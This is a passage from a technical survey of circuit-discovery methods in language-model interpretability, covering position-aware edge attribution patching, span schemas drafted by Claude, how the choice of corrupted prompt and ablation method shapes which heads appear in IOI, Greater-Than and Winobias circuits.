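Here vₛ is the head's value vector at an earlier token s (or at t itself), aₜₛ is the weight that the head gives to that token, and W_O is the matrix that converts the result into the form in which the head adds it to the residual stream. The weights come from a softmax over the matches between the query at t and the keys at all available tokens:

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ / √d)

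where d is the length of the key vectors. The head at s can influence the head at t through three edges, one each for the value, the key and the query. For each edge, PEAP works out what the head's output would be if just that item came from the corrupted run.

Replacing the value at s changes what the head copies from that token but leaves all weights alone. The new output is

z*ₜ = zₜ + aₜₛ W_O (v′ₛ − vₛ)

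Replacing the key at s changes how well that token matches the query. In the softmax, qₜ · k′ₛ takes the place of qₜ · kₛ. Since the weights must still add up to 1, the other tokens' weights change as well, and the new output is

z*ₜ = W_O Σᵣ a*ₜᵣ vᵣ

with a* for the new weights. Replacing the query gives an output of the same form. The query belongs to position t and would normally affect the match with every token, but PEAP uses the corrupted query only for the match with s, so q′ₜ · kₛ replaces qₜ · kₛ and all other matches stay as they were. This restriction makes it possible to assign the effect to a particular pair of positions.

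The score in all three cases is the change in the head's output times the gradient of the metric with respect to that output:

S ≈ (z*ₜ − zₜ) · ∇M(x), with the gradient taken at zₜ

For example, a head might output single numbers and have W_O equal to 1. At the third token, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to tokens with values 2, 0 and 1, so its output is 1.5. If the corrupted value at the first token is 0, the output falls to 0.1, a change of −1.4. With a gradient of 0.4, the value edge's score is −1.4 × 0.4 = −0.56.

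Now suppose the corrupted key at the first token makes the match one-seventh as strong after the exponential. The proportions become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which the softmax scales up to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The output is then 0.75, and the key edge has a score of −0.75 × 0.4 = −0.30. A corrupted query that weakened the match by the same factor would give its edge the same score.

PEAP calculates the change inside the attention head exactly and uses the linear approximation only for what happens afterwards. The queries, keys and values are available from the two runs that EAP already needs. For ordinary edges, which stay at one position, PEAP still uses EAP's formula.

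Keeping token positions separate makes the graph much larger. A Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens in GPT-2 small, so the graph contains 12 copies of the original 32,491 edges. Each of the 78 pairs of positions (including each position paired with itself) also adds three crossing edges for each of the 144 heads, or 33,696 in all. This brings the total to about 424,000 edges. For IOI prompts, which are longer, Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

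To build a circuit, they adapt Hanna and colleagues' procedure, which works outwards from the logits. In their version, a path can move to an earlier token whenever it passes through a crossing edge. Finally, they delete any node that has no path from the embeddings.

### Greater-Than with and without positions

Greater-Than is the simplest test for PEAP because every prompt has the same 12-token form. Haklay and colleagues compared PEAP with ordinary EAP at many circuit sizes, using 500 prompts for discovery and another 500 for testing. They measured soft and hard faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same most likely next token.

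The position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with what Haklay and colleagues describe as "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". A circuit found without positions has to include each of its edges at every position, so one ordinary edge apparently counts as 12 on a 12-token prompt. If every edge mattered at exactly one token, removing the other 11 copies would by itself make the circuit 12 times smaller. Any further reduction would have to come from choosing better edges or dropping unneeded connections between tokens.

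Haklay and colleagues also compared PEAP with plain EAP rather than EAP-IG. Plain EAP can miss important edges when the gradient is close to zero, so a better way of scoring edges without positions might close part of the gap.

### Why prompts do not line up

Averaging scores over prompts requires that a position mean the same thing in each of them. In Greater-Than, the eighth token is always the last two digits of the start year. IOI prompts are less regular, as these two from the standard dataset show:

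- Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to
- Then, Jessica and Elizabeth went to the office. Jessica gave a drink to

Both prompts have 15 tokens in GPT-2 small, counting punctuation. The 11th token is "and" in the first prompt and the second occurrence of "Jessica" in the other. The repeated name in the first prompt comes two tokens later, where the second prompt has "a". If we averaged the scores at the 11th position, we would mix the effect of a conjunction with that of the most informative name in the sentence. Prompts of different lengths add another problem, because some positions exist only in the longer ones.

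Researchers had dealt with this by using one rigid template or by marking a few important tokens by hand, as in the 2022 IOI circuit. According to Haklay and colleagues, automatic methods that distinguished between token positions had been used only on narrow or highly templated data.

They address this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt in the dataset. Each span covers one or more consecutive tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one span. For example, in Greater-Than sentences, a span for the subject could hold "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. The two subjects then count as the same position even though they have different lengths.

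### One prompt, span by span

Haklay and colleagues give this example of a schema applied to an IOI prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Number of tokens | Span |
|---|---|---|
| While | 1 | Temporal Context |
| Jason and Crystal | 3 | Primary Subjects |
| were commuting to the hospital | 5 | Initial Action |
| , | 1 | Transition |
| Jason | 1 | Active Subject |
| gave | 1 | Secondary Action |
| a kiss | 2 | Object |
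| to | 1 | Final Preposition |

The schema replaces 15 token positions with eight spans. Haklay and colleagues then define an abstract graph with one copy of each component per span, as if the prompt had eight tokens. An edge from a component in span A to a component in span B stands for every edge in the model's graph between the same two components that runs from a token in A to a token in B.

PEAP first scores the edges between tokens in each prompt. The score of an abstract edge e is the sum over its group, averaged over the n prompts:

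S̄(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ S(e′, xᵢ), where the inner sum covers every edge e′ in prompt i that belongs to e

In this prompt, head 9.9 has a group of three value edges from Primary Subjects to Final Preposition, which run from "Jason", "and" and "Crystal" to the last "to". Suppose corrupting the value at "Crystal", the right answer, changes the logit difference by −0.9, corrupting it at the first "Jason" changes it by +0.5, and corrupting it at "and" has no effect. The group's score is the sum, −0.4. If two other prompts give −0.6 and −0.2 for the same spans, the abstract edge has an average score of −0.4, regardless of how long the three prompts are.

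The schema removes cancellation and overestimation between spans, but both can still occur within a span. In this example, the two names have opposite effects that cancel when the schema adds them up, because they share a span. Initial Action has five tokens here, so an edge with a small effect at each of them can be overestimated when its five scores are added.

To test faithfulness, Haklay and colleagues map the abstract circuit back to the edges in each test prompt. They keep every edge that belongs to one of the circuit's abstract edges and ablate the rest. The number of edges kept can vary between prompts, so they report the average circuit size.

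### Letting a language model write the schema

Designing a schema takes time and some idea of how the model performs the task. Haklay and colleagues tried to automate the work with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. They showed Claude three groups of five prompts and had it draft a schema for each group. Claude then merged the drafts into one schema and applied it to all 15 prompts. If this failed on at least 20% of the prompts, the process started again. Once a schema passed, Claude applied it separately to every prompt in the dataset.

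A program checked whether each division was valid, with all spans present in the right order and every token covered once. Haklay and colleagues discarded prompts with invalid divisions and counted a run as successful if at least 90% of prompts were valid. They ran the whole pipeline three times per task and used the run with the most valid prompts for their main results. Validity varied widely between runs in some cases. On IOI prompts with the indirect object first, schemas for GPT-2 small were valid on 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of prompts. They also tried Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o as schema writers, but neither met the requirements.

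A valid division can still put words in the wrong spans, so a person applied the same schemas by hand. In the reported runs, the person and Claude agreed on 81.5% to 100% of spans, depending on the task and model.

Claude's first schemas had another weakness. They reflected how a reader might divide a sentence, with no information about which tokens matter to the model under study. Haklay and colleagues therefore added a saliency mask to each prompt. The saliency of token t is

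s(t) = ‖eₜ · ∇M(x)‖

where eₜ is the token's embedding and the gradient is taken with respect to that embedding. They convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax, and mark every token with more than an average share. In the sentence about Michael and Matthew, the marked tokens are the three names and "afterwards". Claude then had instructions to give a token its own span if the masks marked tokens in that role across many prompts.

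One schema that Claude wrote using masks has ten spans, including separate ones for "First Person", "Conjunction" and "Second Person". This schema would keep the scores of −0.9 and +0.5 from the earlier example separate.

### Results on three tasks

In the Greater-Than schemas, Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span without the mask, but with it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema does. This division makes sense because the model needs the last two digits to determine which end years are late enough, and the corrupted prompt changes only those digits. The circuits from the masked schema were about as faithful as those from the human one. The schema without a mask gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at large sizes, so the better choice still depends on how large a circuit is acceptable.

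On IOI, all three kinds of schema gave better circuits for their size than the method without positions, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. The differences among the schemas are less clear. For GPT-2 small, masked schemas closely matched the human schema in the main results, but in some of the other runs the mask made little difference. For Llama, Claude's schemas did slightly better than the human schema in the main results, but there was no clear difference over all three runs. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema may not suit Llama as well because it builds on work on GPT-2 small.

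The third task comes from Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them". The prompt then ends with "The pronoun she refers to the", and the model has to supply the next word. The right answer is "doctor", but on prompts of this type Llama-3-8B chose the stereotypical answer 64.8% of the time and the right one 34.5% of the time. Haklay and colleagues kept only the prompts with the stereotypical answer, since they wanted the circuit behind the bias. (They used average activations in place of corrupted prompts, because different contrasts would have isolated different parts of the behaviour.)

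The masked schemas again did about as well as the human one, although the human schema tended to reach the same level with fewer edges. Unexpectedly, soft faithfulness first fell sharply as the circuits grew, apparently because the smallest circuits favoured the right answer over the biased one. They often predicted "doctor" where the full model predicts "nurse", and the bias appeared only with more edges. This happened with every schema and was stronger in position-aware circuits than in circuits without positions.

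Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers at once and that the model's answer depends on a delicate balance. They leave this balance for others to examine. A small circuit for this task could lead a researcher to think that the model resolves the pronoun correctly.

### A schema is also a choice

A schema must have the same spans in the same order in every prompt. Otherwise some edges would have to run from a later token to an earlier one, which is impossible in these models. IOI breaks this rule because its ABBA and BABA prompts put the two names in opposite orders. Haklay and colleagues therefore treated them as two datasets, each with its own schema. One schema can cover both orders only if the two names share a span, which mixes signals that researchers would want to separate.

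This division suits GPT-2 small, whose circuits cluster by name order in Franco and colleagues' experiment. In Pythia-160M, circuits cluster by wording instead, but a researcher using a schema would still have to look for one ABBA circuit and one BABA circuit, and different wordings could share a circuit. Finding two separate circuits would then be a result of the method and little evidence of whether the model treats the two orders differently.

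The size of the spans also matters. A schema with a single span for the whole prompt adds up the scores at all positions, so it has both errors in full. Using one span per token avoids both errors but works only if all prompts line up. Schemas between these extremes are compromises, and Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for them. They judge a schema by how faithful its circuits are at a given size, but the Greater-Than results show that the best schema by this measure can differ between small and large circuits.

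Masks make the compromise depend on the model as well as the task. This helps when describing one model, because its important tokens get their own spans, but it makes two models harder to compare, because their circuits may consist of edges between different spans. Templates whose sentences have different structures are harder to compare for the same reason. For such comparisons, researchers have to find a common schema or drop the positions again, as Franco and colleagues did when they measured the distance between circuits.

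### Position-aware circuits in later work

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* applies PEAP to five much larger models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Its tasks require the model to relate separate parts of a prompt, such as two sentences that may or may not mean the same thing, so edges between tokens are essential. The study avoids schemas by using clean and corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens. For edges between tokens, it gives only the value formula. Its scores therefore cover what attention heads move between tokens but leave out the effect of keys and queries on where those heads attend.

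Scores can also cancel across prompt pairs. The study's metric is the model's expected rating, and the clean prompt should get the higher rating in half the pairs and the corrupted prompt in the other half. An edge that transmits the rating would therefore get a positive score in one half and a negative score in the other. Multiplying each pair's scores by +1 or −1, depending on which prompt the model rates higher, prevents this cancellation.

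In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference between the clean and corrupted ratings. The same number of random edges recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that small position-aware circuits exist in larger models, but it doesn't show how large circuits without positions would have to be on the same tasks. Tracing position-aware circuits also takes a lot of computation. One task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges, and the study limited each task to 100–500 pairs of prompts. The study's measure of overlap between circuits from different tasks ignores positions.

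Other studies distinguish between positions without using PEAP. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) examines how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from examples in its prompt. In the paper's circuits, each example's input is one position and its output is another, even if they contain several tokens, so these positions are much like the spans of a schema. *Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It assigns every token one of six roles, including image, question and the position where the model gives its answer, and a learned mask determines which components stay active for each role. The prompt format fixes the roles in advance, so there is less to decide than in an ordinary schema, but all the words of a question share one role.

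Adding up scores over positions can also hide how a head changes during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the heads responsible for subject-verb agreement during training, on phrases like "the keys on the cabinet". For each head, it measures how much of the head's effect remains when only attention from the prediction position to one earlier word is counted. Two heads in layer 15 draw almost entirely on the subject. A head in layer 13 starts with a weak connection to the subject, becomes the strongest of the group late in training, and by then also reads from the preposition. Scores summed over positions would show this head becoming more important, but not that it had started reading from the preposition.

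Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether different inputs make the model use the same edges at different positions, using their word-frequency bands. For the edges that two circuits share, they compared how each edge's score is distributed over the five positions. The distributions were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same band and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different bands. The difference between same-band and different-band pairs is statistically reliable in all five models, but it amounts to only one or two percentage points of an edge's score moving to another position. The researchers do not count it as evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently, because they did not test whether circuits with fixed positions transfer between bands.

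The clean and corrupted prompts are identical at the 17 earlier positions, so every edge there scores exactly zero, even though the model needs the words there to find the answer.

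## What does the choice of corrupted prompt decide?

In any task, an edge gets credit only for carrying information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model's computation can appear in the circuit. In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, most of the prompt adds nothing to the circuit because that part is the same in both prompts.

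### Why shared information scores zero

EAP multiplies a gradient by z′ᵤ,ₜ − zᵤ,ₜ, the difference between the outputs of component u at token position t in the corrupted and clean runs. If the two outputs are the same, the score is zero, however large the gradient is. Exact patching also gives zero, because it replaces a value with an identical one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

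Word order adds a stricter limit in models that pass information only forwards. Suppose two prompts have the same tokens up to position d and differ at d. Their embeddings before d are then identical. In the first layer, an attention head at one of these positions reads only that position and earlier ones, and an MLP block reads only its own position. They receive identical inputs and produce identical outputs, so the inputs to the second layer are identical too. The same argument applies to every later layer, which gives

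z′ᵤ,ₜ = zᵤ,ₜ for every component u and every t < d

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens in GPT-2 small. If the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John", the tenth token, all edges at the first nine positions score exactly zero.

Position-aware methods have the same limit. PEAP scores value, key and query edges between tokens. The values and keys at the first nine tokens are the same in both runs, so their edges score zero, including the value edge through which head 9.9 moves Mary's name to the end of the sentence. The corresponding query edge can still have a nonzero score because the query belongs to the last token. The circuit can therefore show that something made head 9.9 attend to "Mary", but not how the name got from there to the output.

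### One sentence, four corrupted versions

Researchers have used at least four corrupted versions of this sentence. The table lists the three names in each version in the order they appear. In the clean prompt, the names are Mary, John and John.

| Names in corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt | Known heads whose usual work scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan, David, Sarah | none | every name, and whether one repeats | none |
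| Mary, John, Sally | none | whether a name repeats, and which | Previous Token Heads |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | which name repeats | Previous Token Heads |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | where each name stands | Name Mover Heads (nearly zero) |

Wang and colleagues (2022), and later Haklay and colleagues, corrupted the prompt by replacing its names with three unrelated ones, which removes the original names and the repetition but keeps the rest of the sentence. The two prompts first differ at the second token, so every class of head in the 2022 circuit can show an effect. Components that only detect that a name should come next cannot, because that is true of both prompts.

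The two versions that change only the third name match the clean prompt for the first nine tokens, so the Previous Token Heads, which act within those tokens, cannot score. If the third name is "Sally", no name occurs twice in the corrupted prompt, and a component that detects repetition can score. If it is "Mary", both prompts repeat a name, so a component that registers only that some name has occurred twice has the same output in both and cannot score. The Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads can still score because they also carry information about which name was repeated or its position.

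Reversing the first two names leaves the answer unchanged. The Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" in both runs, so their output hardly differs. The S-Inhibition Heads are another matter. In the clean prompt they steer the Name Movers away from the second name, and in the corrupted prompt away from the first. In the clean run, that corrupted signal would steer the Name Movers away from Mary. Heads that carry position could therefore get large scores even though the two prompts have the same answer. (This prediction follows from the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads.)

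However, a corrupted prompt that keeps the answer is useless for measuring faithfulness, because the formula divides by the difference between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, which is then almost zero. If the model scores 3.8 on the clean prompt and 3.6 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 3.5 has a faithfulness of (3.5 − 3.6) / (3.8 − 3.6), or −0.5, even though its score is close to the model's 3.8.

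### The same heads under two corruptions

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of corrupted token matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored the clean output of one attention head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In one experiment they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". In another they left it alone and replaced the first two names with random ones. These are the results with the logit difference as the metric, averaged over 500 prompts:

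| Heads | Third name changed | First two names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Both columns use the same model, task and patching method, but the first is missing most of the heads that write the answer, and the second is missing all the heads that steer them.

The result for the S-Inhibition Heads is probably zero because "Mary" doesn't occur anywhere in the corrupted prompt when the first two names are random. These heads only steer attention, so restoring one can't make the model output a name that isn't there. Restoring a Name Mover can still make the model output "Mary" because the head's clean output already contains that name.

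The table also shows that a head can go undetected even when the corruption changes what it does. Changing the third name alters what all three Name Movers do, but only head 9.9 had an effect large enough to be detected. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of corrupted token.

### Which run receives the patch

Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations in a corrupted run, a method called denoising. Noising is the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give quite different results, and they explain why using a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B.

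| How C works | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | breaks the behaviour | has no effect |
| C needs either A or B | has no effect | restores the behaviour |

Denoising A does not restore the behavior in the first row because B is still corrupted, and noising A does not break it in the second row because B still works. A Name Mover fits the first row because it needs both a name to copy and a signal that directs its attention. Noising the S-Inhibition Heads should therefore reveal them, even with the corruption Zhang and Nanda used when they missed these heads. They did not test noising.

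The backup heads of IOI are closer to the second row. If a patch disables a regular Name Mover, they replace part of its effect, which makes the regular head look less important under noising. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which such backups made up for about 70% of a lost effect. The remaining 30% was usually still large enough to notice.

They also describe an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Peace", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs and scores zero in either direction. Either the patching direction or the corrupted prompt can therefore hide a component, and correcting one doesn't correct the other.

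Some datasets already contain pairs of texts that can serve as clean and corrupted inputs. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score answers by how well people are likely to rate them. It uses the preferred answer in a pair as the clean text and the rejected one as the corrupted text, with noising as the default. This avoids the work of designing prompts, but the two answers may differ in length, tone and content at once, and the resulting scores don't separate the effects of these differences.

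### Years, plural nouns and sums

The Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" has 12 tokens, and its corrupted version changes only the eighth, from "41" to "01". This removes the lower limit on the end year but keeps the event, the century and the sentence structure. Edges at the first seven positions, including "war" and the first "17", score zero. Components that only make the model continue with a two-digit number also get no credit, because a two-digit number should follow both prompts.

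With this corruption, attention heads that move the start year to the end of the sentence can show an effect. Zhang and Nanda used it with the logit difference as their metric and found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4. Earlier, more elaborate methods had also found the first four.

Using "01" every time makes the contrast stronger for some prompts than for others. The forty end years from 02 to 41 are correct when the start year is 1701 but wrong when it is 1741. For a start year of 1703, only two end years, 02 and 03, differ in this way. Prompts with late start years therefore probably have more influence on the average score.

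In subject-verb agreement, the corrupted version of "The keys on the cabinet" is "The key on the cabinet". The prompts differ only in the number of the first noun, so components that carry this information to the verb can have nonzero scores. Components that determine that a verb should come next score zero, as do edges from the embedding of "cabinet", even though this singular noun may draw the model towards a singular verb. To study that effect, a researcher could change "cabinet" to "cabinets" instead, but then every edge at "keys" would score zero.

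*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) argues that the corrupted prompt "defines the task to a large extent". If the corrupted prompt replaces one name with a random one, it argues, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from producing the right name. The benchmark therefore assigns fixed corrupted prompts to every clean prompt. It has eight kinds for IOI, seven for arithmetic, nine for multiple-choice questions about colours and four for school science questions. To evaluate IOI circuits, it uses the version that changes only the third name. To find where a model represents a particular piece of information, it runs separate tests with versions that reorder or exchange the names.

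Its arithmetic prompts show that changing only one number can hide part of the circuit. The clean prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" has one corrupted version with two new numbers, 42 and 29, and another that changes only 64 to 61. With the second version, every edge at "27" scores zero, although the model needs that number to work out the sum. Mueller and colleagues mainly use the version with two new numbers.

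The science questions are an even clearer case. One asks how a tiger gets its stripes, and the right choice is "from its parents". The four corrupted versions change the order of the choices, their labels or both, but never the question. The first difference always comes after the question, so every edge at the question's tokens scores zero. A circuit found this way can show how the model picks a letter, but not how it processes the question.

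The benchmark's prompt pairs are fixed, so every method is tested on the same contrast and the comparison is fair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), for example, evaluates its method on these pairs. However, a method that ranks first on them might not rank first on others. On the benchmark's IOI prompts, finding the Previous Token Heads cannot raise a method's score, because those heads do the same thing in both the clean and corrupted runs.

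### A task with no obvious contrast

Winobias, the test for gender bias, has no single natural corrupted prompt. Haklay and colleagues built eight sets of prompts from its sentences. These suggest at least three ways to corrupt the one about the doctor who offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them":

- Changing "she" to "he" keeps "doctor" as the right answer but makes it match the stereotype. The text before the pronoun doesn't change, so edges at "doctor" and "nurse" score zero, including any that retrieve the stereotypes attached to these jobs.
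- Exchanging the two jobs keeps the pronoun but makes "nurse" the right answer. Edges at the jobs can now score, but the model's reading of "she" as female is common to both prompts.
- Changing the ending to "because she might like them" also makes "nurse" the right answer. Everything up to the first "she" scores zero, which leaves the part of the model that uses the ending to work out who is meant.

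Each contrast would isolate only part of the circuit, which is why Haklay and colleagues used mean ablation. It replaces an activation with its average over several prompts. For an edge at one position, the score becomes

S(e, x) ≈ (z̄ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM(x)

where z̄ᵤ is the average output of u. Their average came from 16 examples that covered male and female pronouns and sentences for and against the stereotype. An edge can now score wherever its value differs from this average, including at the two jobs.

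This formula still compares each prompt with the average of 16 Winobias prompts, so whatever those prompts have in common, such as the request to name a person, largely cancels out. The average may also be an activation the model never produces for a real sentence, such as one between those for "he" and "she". Mean ablation allows more kinds of information into the circuit, but a different set of 16 examples would give a different average.

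### Average activations against corrupted prompts

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP once with corrupted prompts and once with average activations, then tested all the resulting circuits with corrupted prompts. Their measure is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better, and random circuits score about 0.7. On IOI in GPT-2 small, corrupted prompts gave 0.03 and average activations gave 0.29. Corrupted prompts also did better in the other ten combinations of model and task, though sometimes by only 0.02 or 0.03.

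As Mueller and colleagues point out, the test favours circuits found with corrupted prompts because it uses the same contrast as the search. They also trained a small model to perform IOI with a known circuit, which let them check the edges directly. In that model, averages scored slightly higher than corrupted prompts (0.78 compared with 0.73), on a scale where 1 means that every true edge ranks above every false one and 0.5 is chance. The difference is small and comes from a single artificial model, but it shows that a circuit can do better on a test with corrupted prompts without being closer to the true circuit.

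The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that this choice sometimes changes very little. They ran EAP-IG with both kinds of replacement and kept the other settings fixed. Six pairs of circuits allow a direct comparison:

| Task | Model | Edges with corrupted prompts | Edges with averages | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
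| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 28 | 16 |

In every pair, the smaller circuit lies entirely within the larger one. The lowest Jaccard index, 0.57 for Greater-Than, is therefore due entirely to extra edges in the larger circuit. The first and last rows are the most informative, because the Llama circuits for IOI and agreement reproduce the model poorly.

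How the average is calculated can matter more. For Greater-Than in the same Llama model, Méloux and colleagues also used a separate average for each token position. The resulting circuit had 33 edges, only about 14 of which were also in the 28-edge circuit from the ordinary average over all positions. It disagreed with the full model on 41% of prompts, compared with 19% for the ordinary-average circuit. A separate average cancels whatever is typical of a position, such as the presence of a year, whereas the ordinary average lets it count as a difference.

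### Noise in place of a word

Early studies of how models recall facts often made corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Meng and colleagues popularised this method in 2022, using noise three times as large as the spread of the embeddings. This method needs no second prompt, so it works even when no similar word of the same length exists.

However, noise removes far more than a chosen piece of information. A noised "John" may no longer look like a name, or even a word, so components that depend on any of these properties can score highly. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on several tasks and got different results on almost all of them. On IOI, with the second "John" as the corrupted token and probability as the metric, noise revealed one of the two Duplicate Token Heads but none of the three Name Movers, while token replacement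 revealed one Name Mover but no Duplicate Token Heads.

Noise also seems to disrupt the model itself. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps this pattern but swaps the names' roles. Under noise, the attention splits, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads brought back the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. Head 0.10, which normally helps by detecting the repeated name, even appeared to do harm under noise.

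In Greater-Than, only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appeared with both noise and token replacement under all three metrics that Zhang and Nanda tried. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as token replacement did. But in addition and subtraction with another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence.

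Méloux and colleagues later searched for circuits in GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5, and measured how much the circuits found at each amplitude overlapped with one another. Relative to its average, the overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits were much more alike than others. The overlap was not necessarily lowest there.

Perhaps noise of this strength changes the model's answer on some prompts but not on others. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a similar threshold in factual recall, where noise slightly weaker than in the 2022 work let the model recover the right answer. Very small circuits could also account for some of the variability. The sweep averages over tasks, and the circuit for one of them, agreement, had a single edge in GPT-2 small. If noise also gives circuits this small, changing that one edge takes the overlap from 1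 to 0.

### A fault in the method or a different question?

Méloux and colleagues conclude from results like these that the structure current methods find depends on the researcher's choices and is not a unique mechanism for the task. On this view, sensitivity to the corrupted prompt is a weakness that researchers should measure and report. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this sensitivity as useful, because each corrupted prompt lets them trace one property while holding the others constant.

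The second view fits the experiments with replaced words better. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names, they found the heads that copy names, and when they changed the third, they found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. These results correspond to what the heads do, so a method that gave the same circuit in both cases would have missed a real difference in function.

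Circuits found with different amounts of noise are harder to justify as answers to different questions. The noise amplitude doesn't correspond to any property of the sentence, so a circuit that appears at 0.2 but not at 0.5 has no obvious interpretation. Differences between the circuits found with ordinary and position-specific averages are also hard to justify this way, unless the researcher had a reason to treat position as part of the task.

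Even when the corrupted prompt is made by replacing words, the name given to a circuit can be too broad. A circuit found by changing only the third name shows how GPT-2 small uses that name once it has processed the first nine tokens. Researchers usually call this a circuit for IOI, and they use the same label for a circuit found by replacing all three names. If two such circuits differ, the corrupted prompts could be the reason, even if the templates and discovery methods also differ.

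A new template can also unintentionally change the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts. In the agreement prompts of Wu and colleagues, the corrupted prompt always switches the noun that determines the verb between singular and plural, but the position of this noun varies, so the part of the sentence that is identical in both prompts varies too. Using the same corruption rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the same components can receive a nonzero score.

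Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt while exploring, to narrow down what each component does, and broad changes when confirming a circuit. For IOI, a broad test would replace all three names in the corrupted prompts and use the activations from those prompts for everything outside the circuit. A circuit without the Previous Token Heads would then lose the information they normally copy from the first "John", and its faithfulness should fall.

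## How does the way of ablating the rest of the model change the verdict on a circuit?

In a faithfulness test, researchers run the circuit normally and overwrite the activations in the rest of the model with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts. These replacement values still feed into the circuit, so they also affect the score, and a circuit that passes with one kind of replacement can fail with another.

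### What each replacement leaves in the model

This example uses an invented component in a model that reads 14-token IOI prompts, half of them ABBA and half BABA. At the last token, the component writes two numbers. The first is always 10 and signals to later components that a name comes next. The second is +1 if the correct name came first in the prompt and −1 if it came second. At the other 13 tokens, both numbers are 0. The table shows what later components receive at the last token of an ABBA prompt.

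| Replacement | "A name comes next" | "The right name came first" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation (one average over all prompts and positions) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Position-specific mean ablation (an average for each position) | 10 | 0 |
| Resample ablation (the activation from a BABA prompt) | 10 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes everything, but as Li and Subramani note, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. A position-specific mean removes only what varies between prompts at that position, while an ordinary mean also removes most of what is typical of the position. Resample ablation uses activations from another prompt, either a random one or, as in most work on edges, the paired corrupted prompt. It keeps what the two prompts have in common and replaces the rest with information about the other prompt, which in this case points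 to the wrong name.

If a circuit leaves out a component that does the same thing on every prompt, the circuit is likely to score very badly under zero ablation and very well under resample ablation, as *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested published circuits, changing one part of the method at a time.

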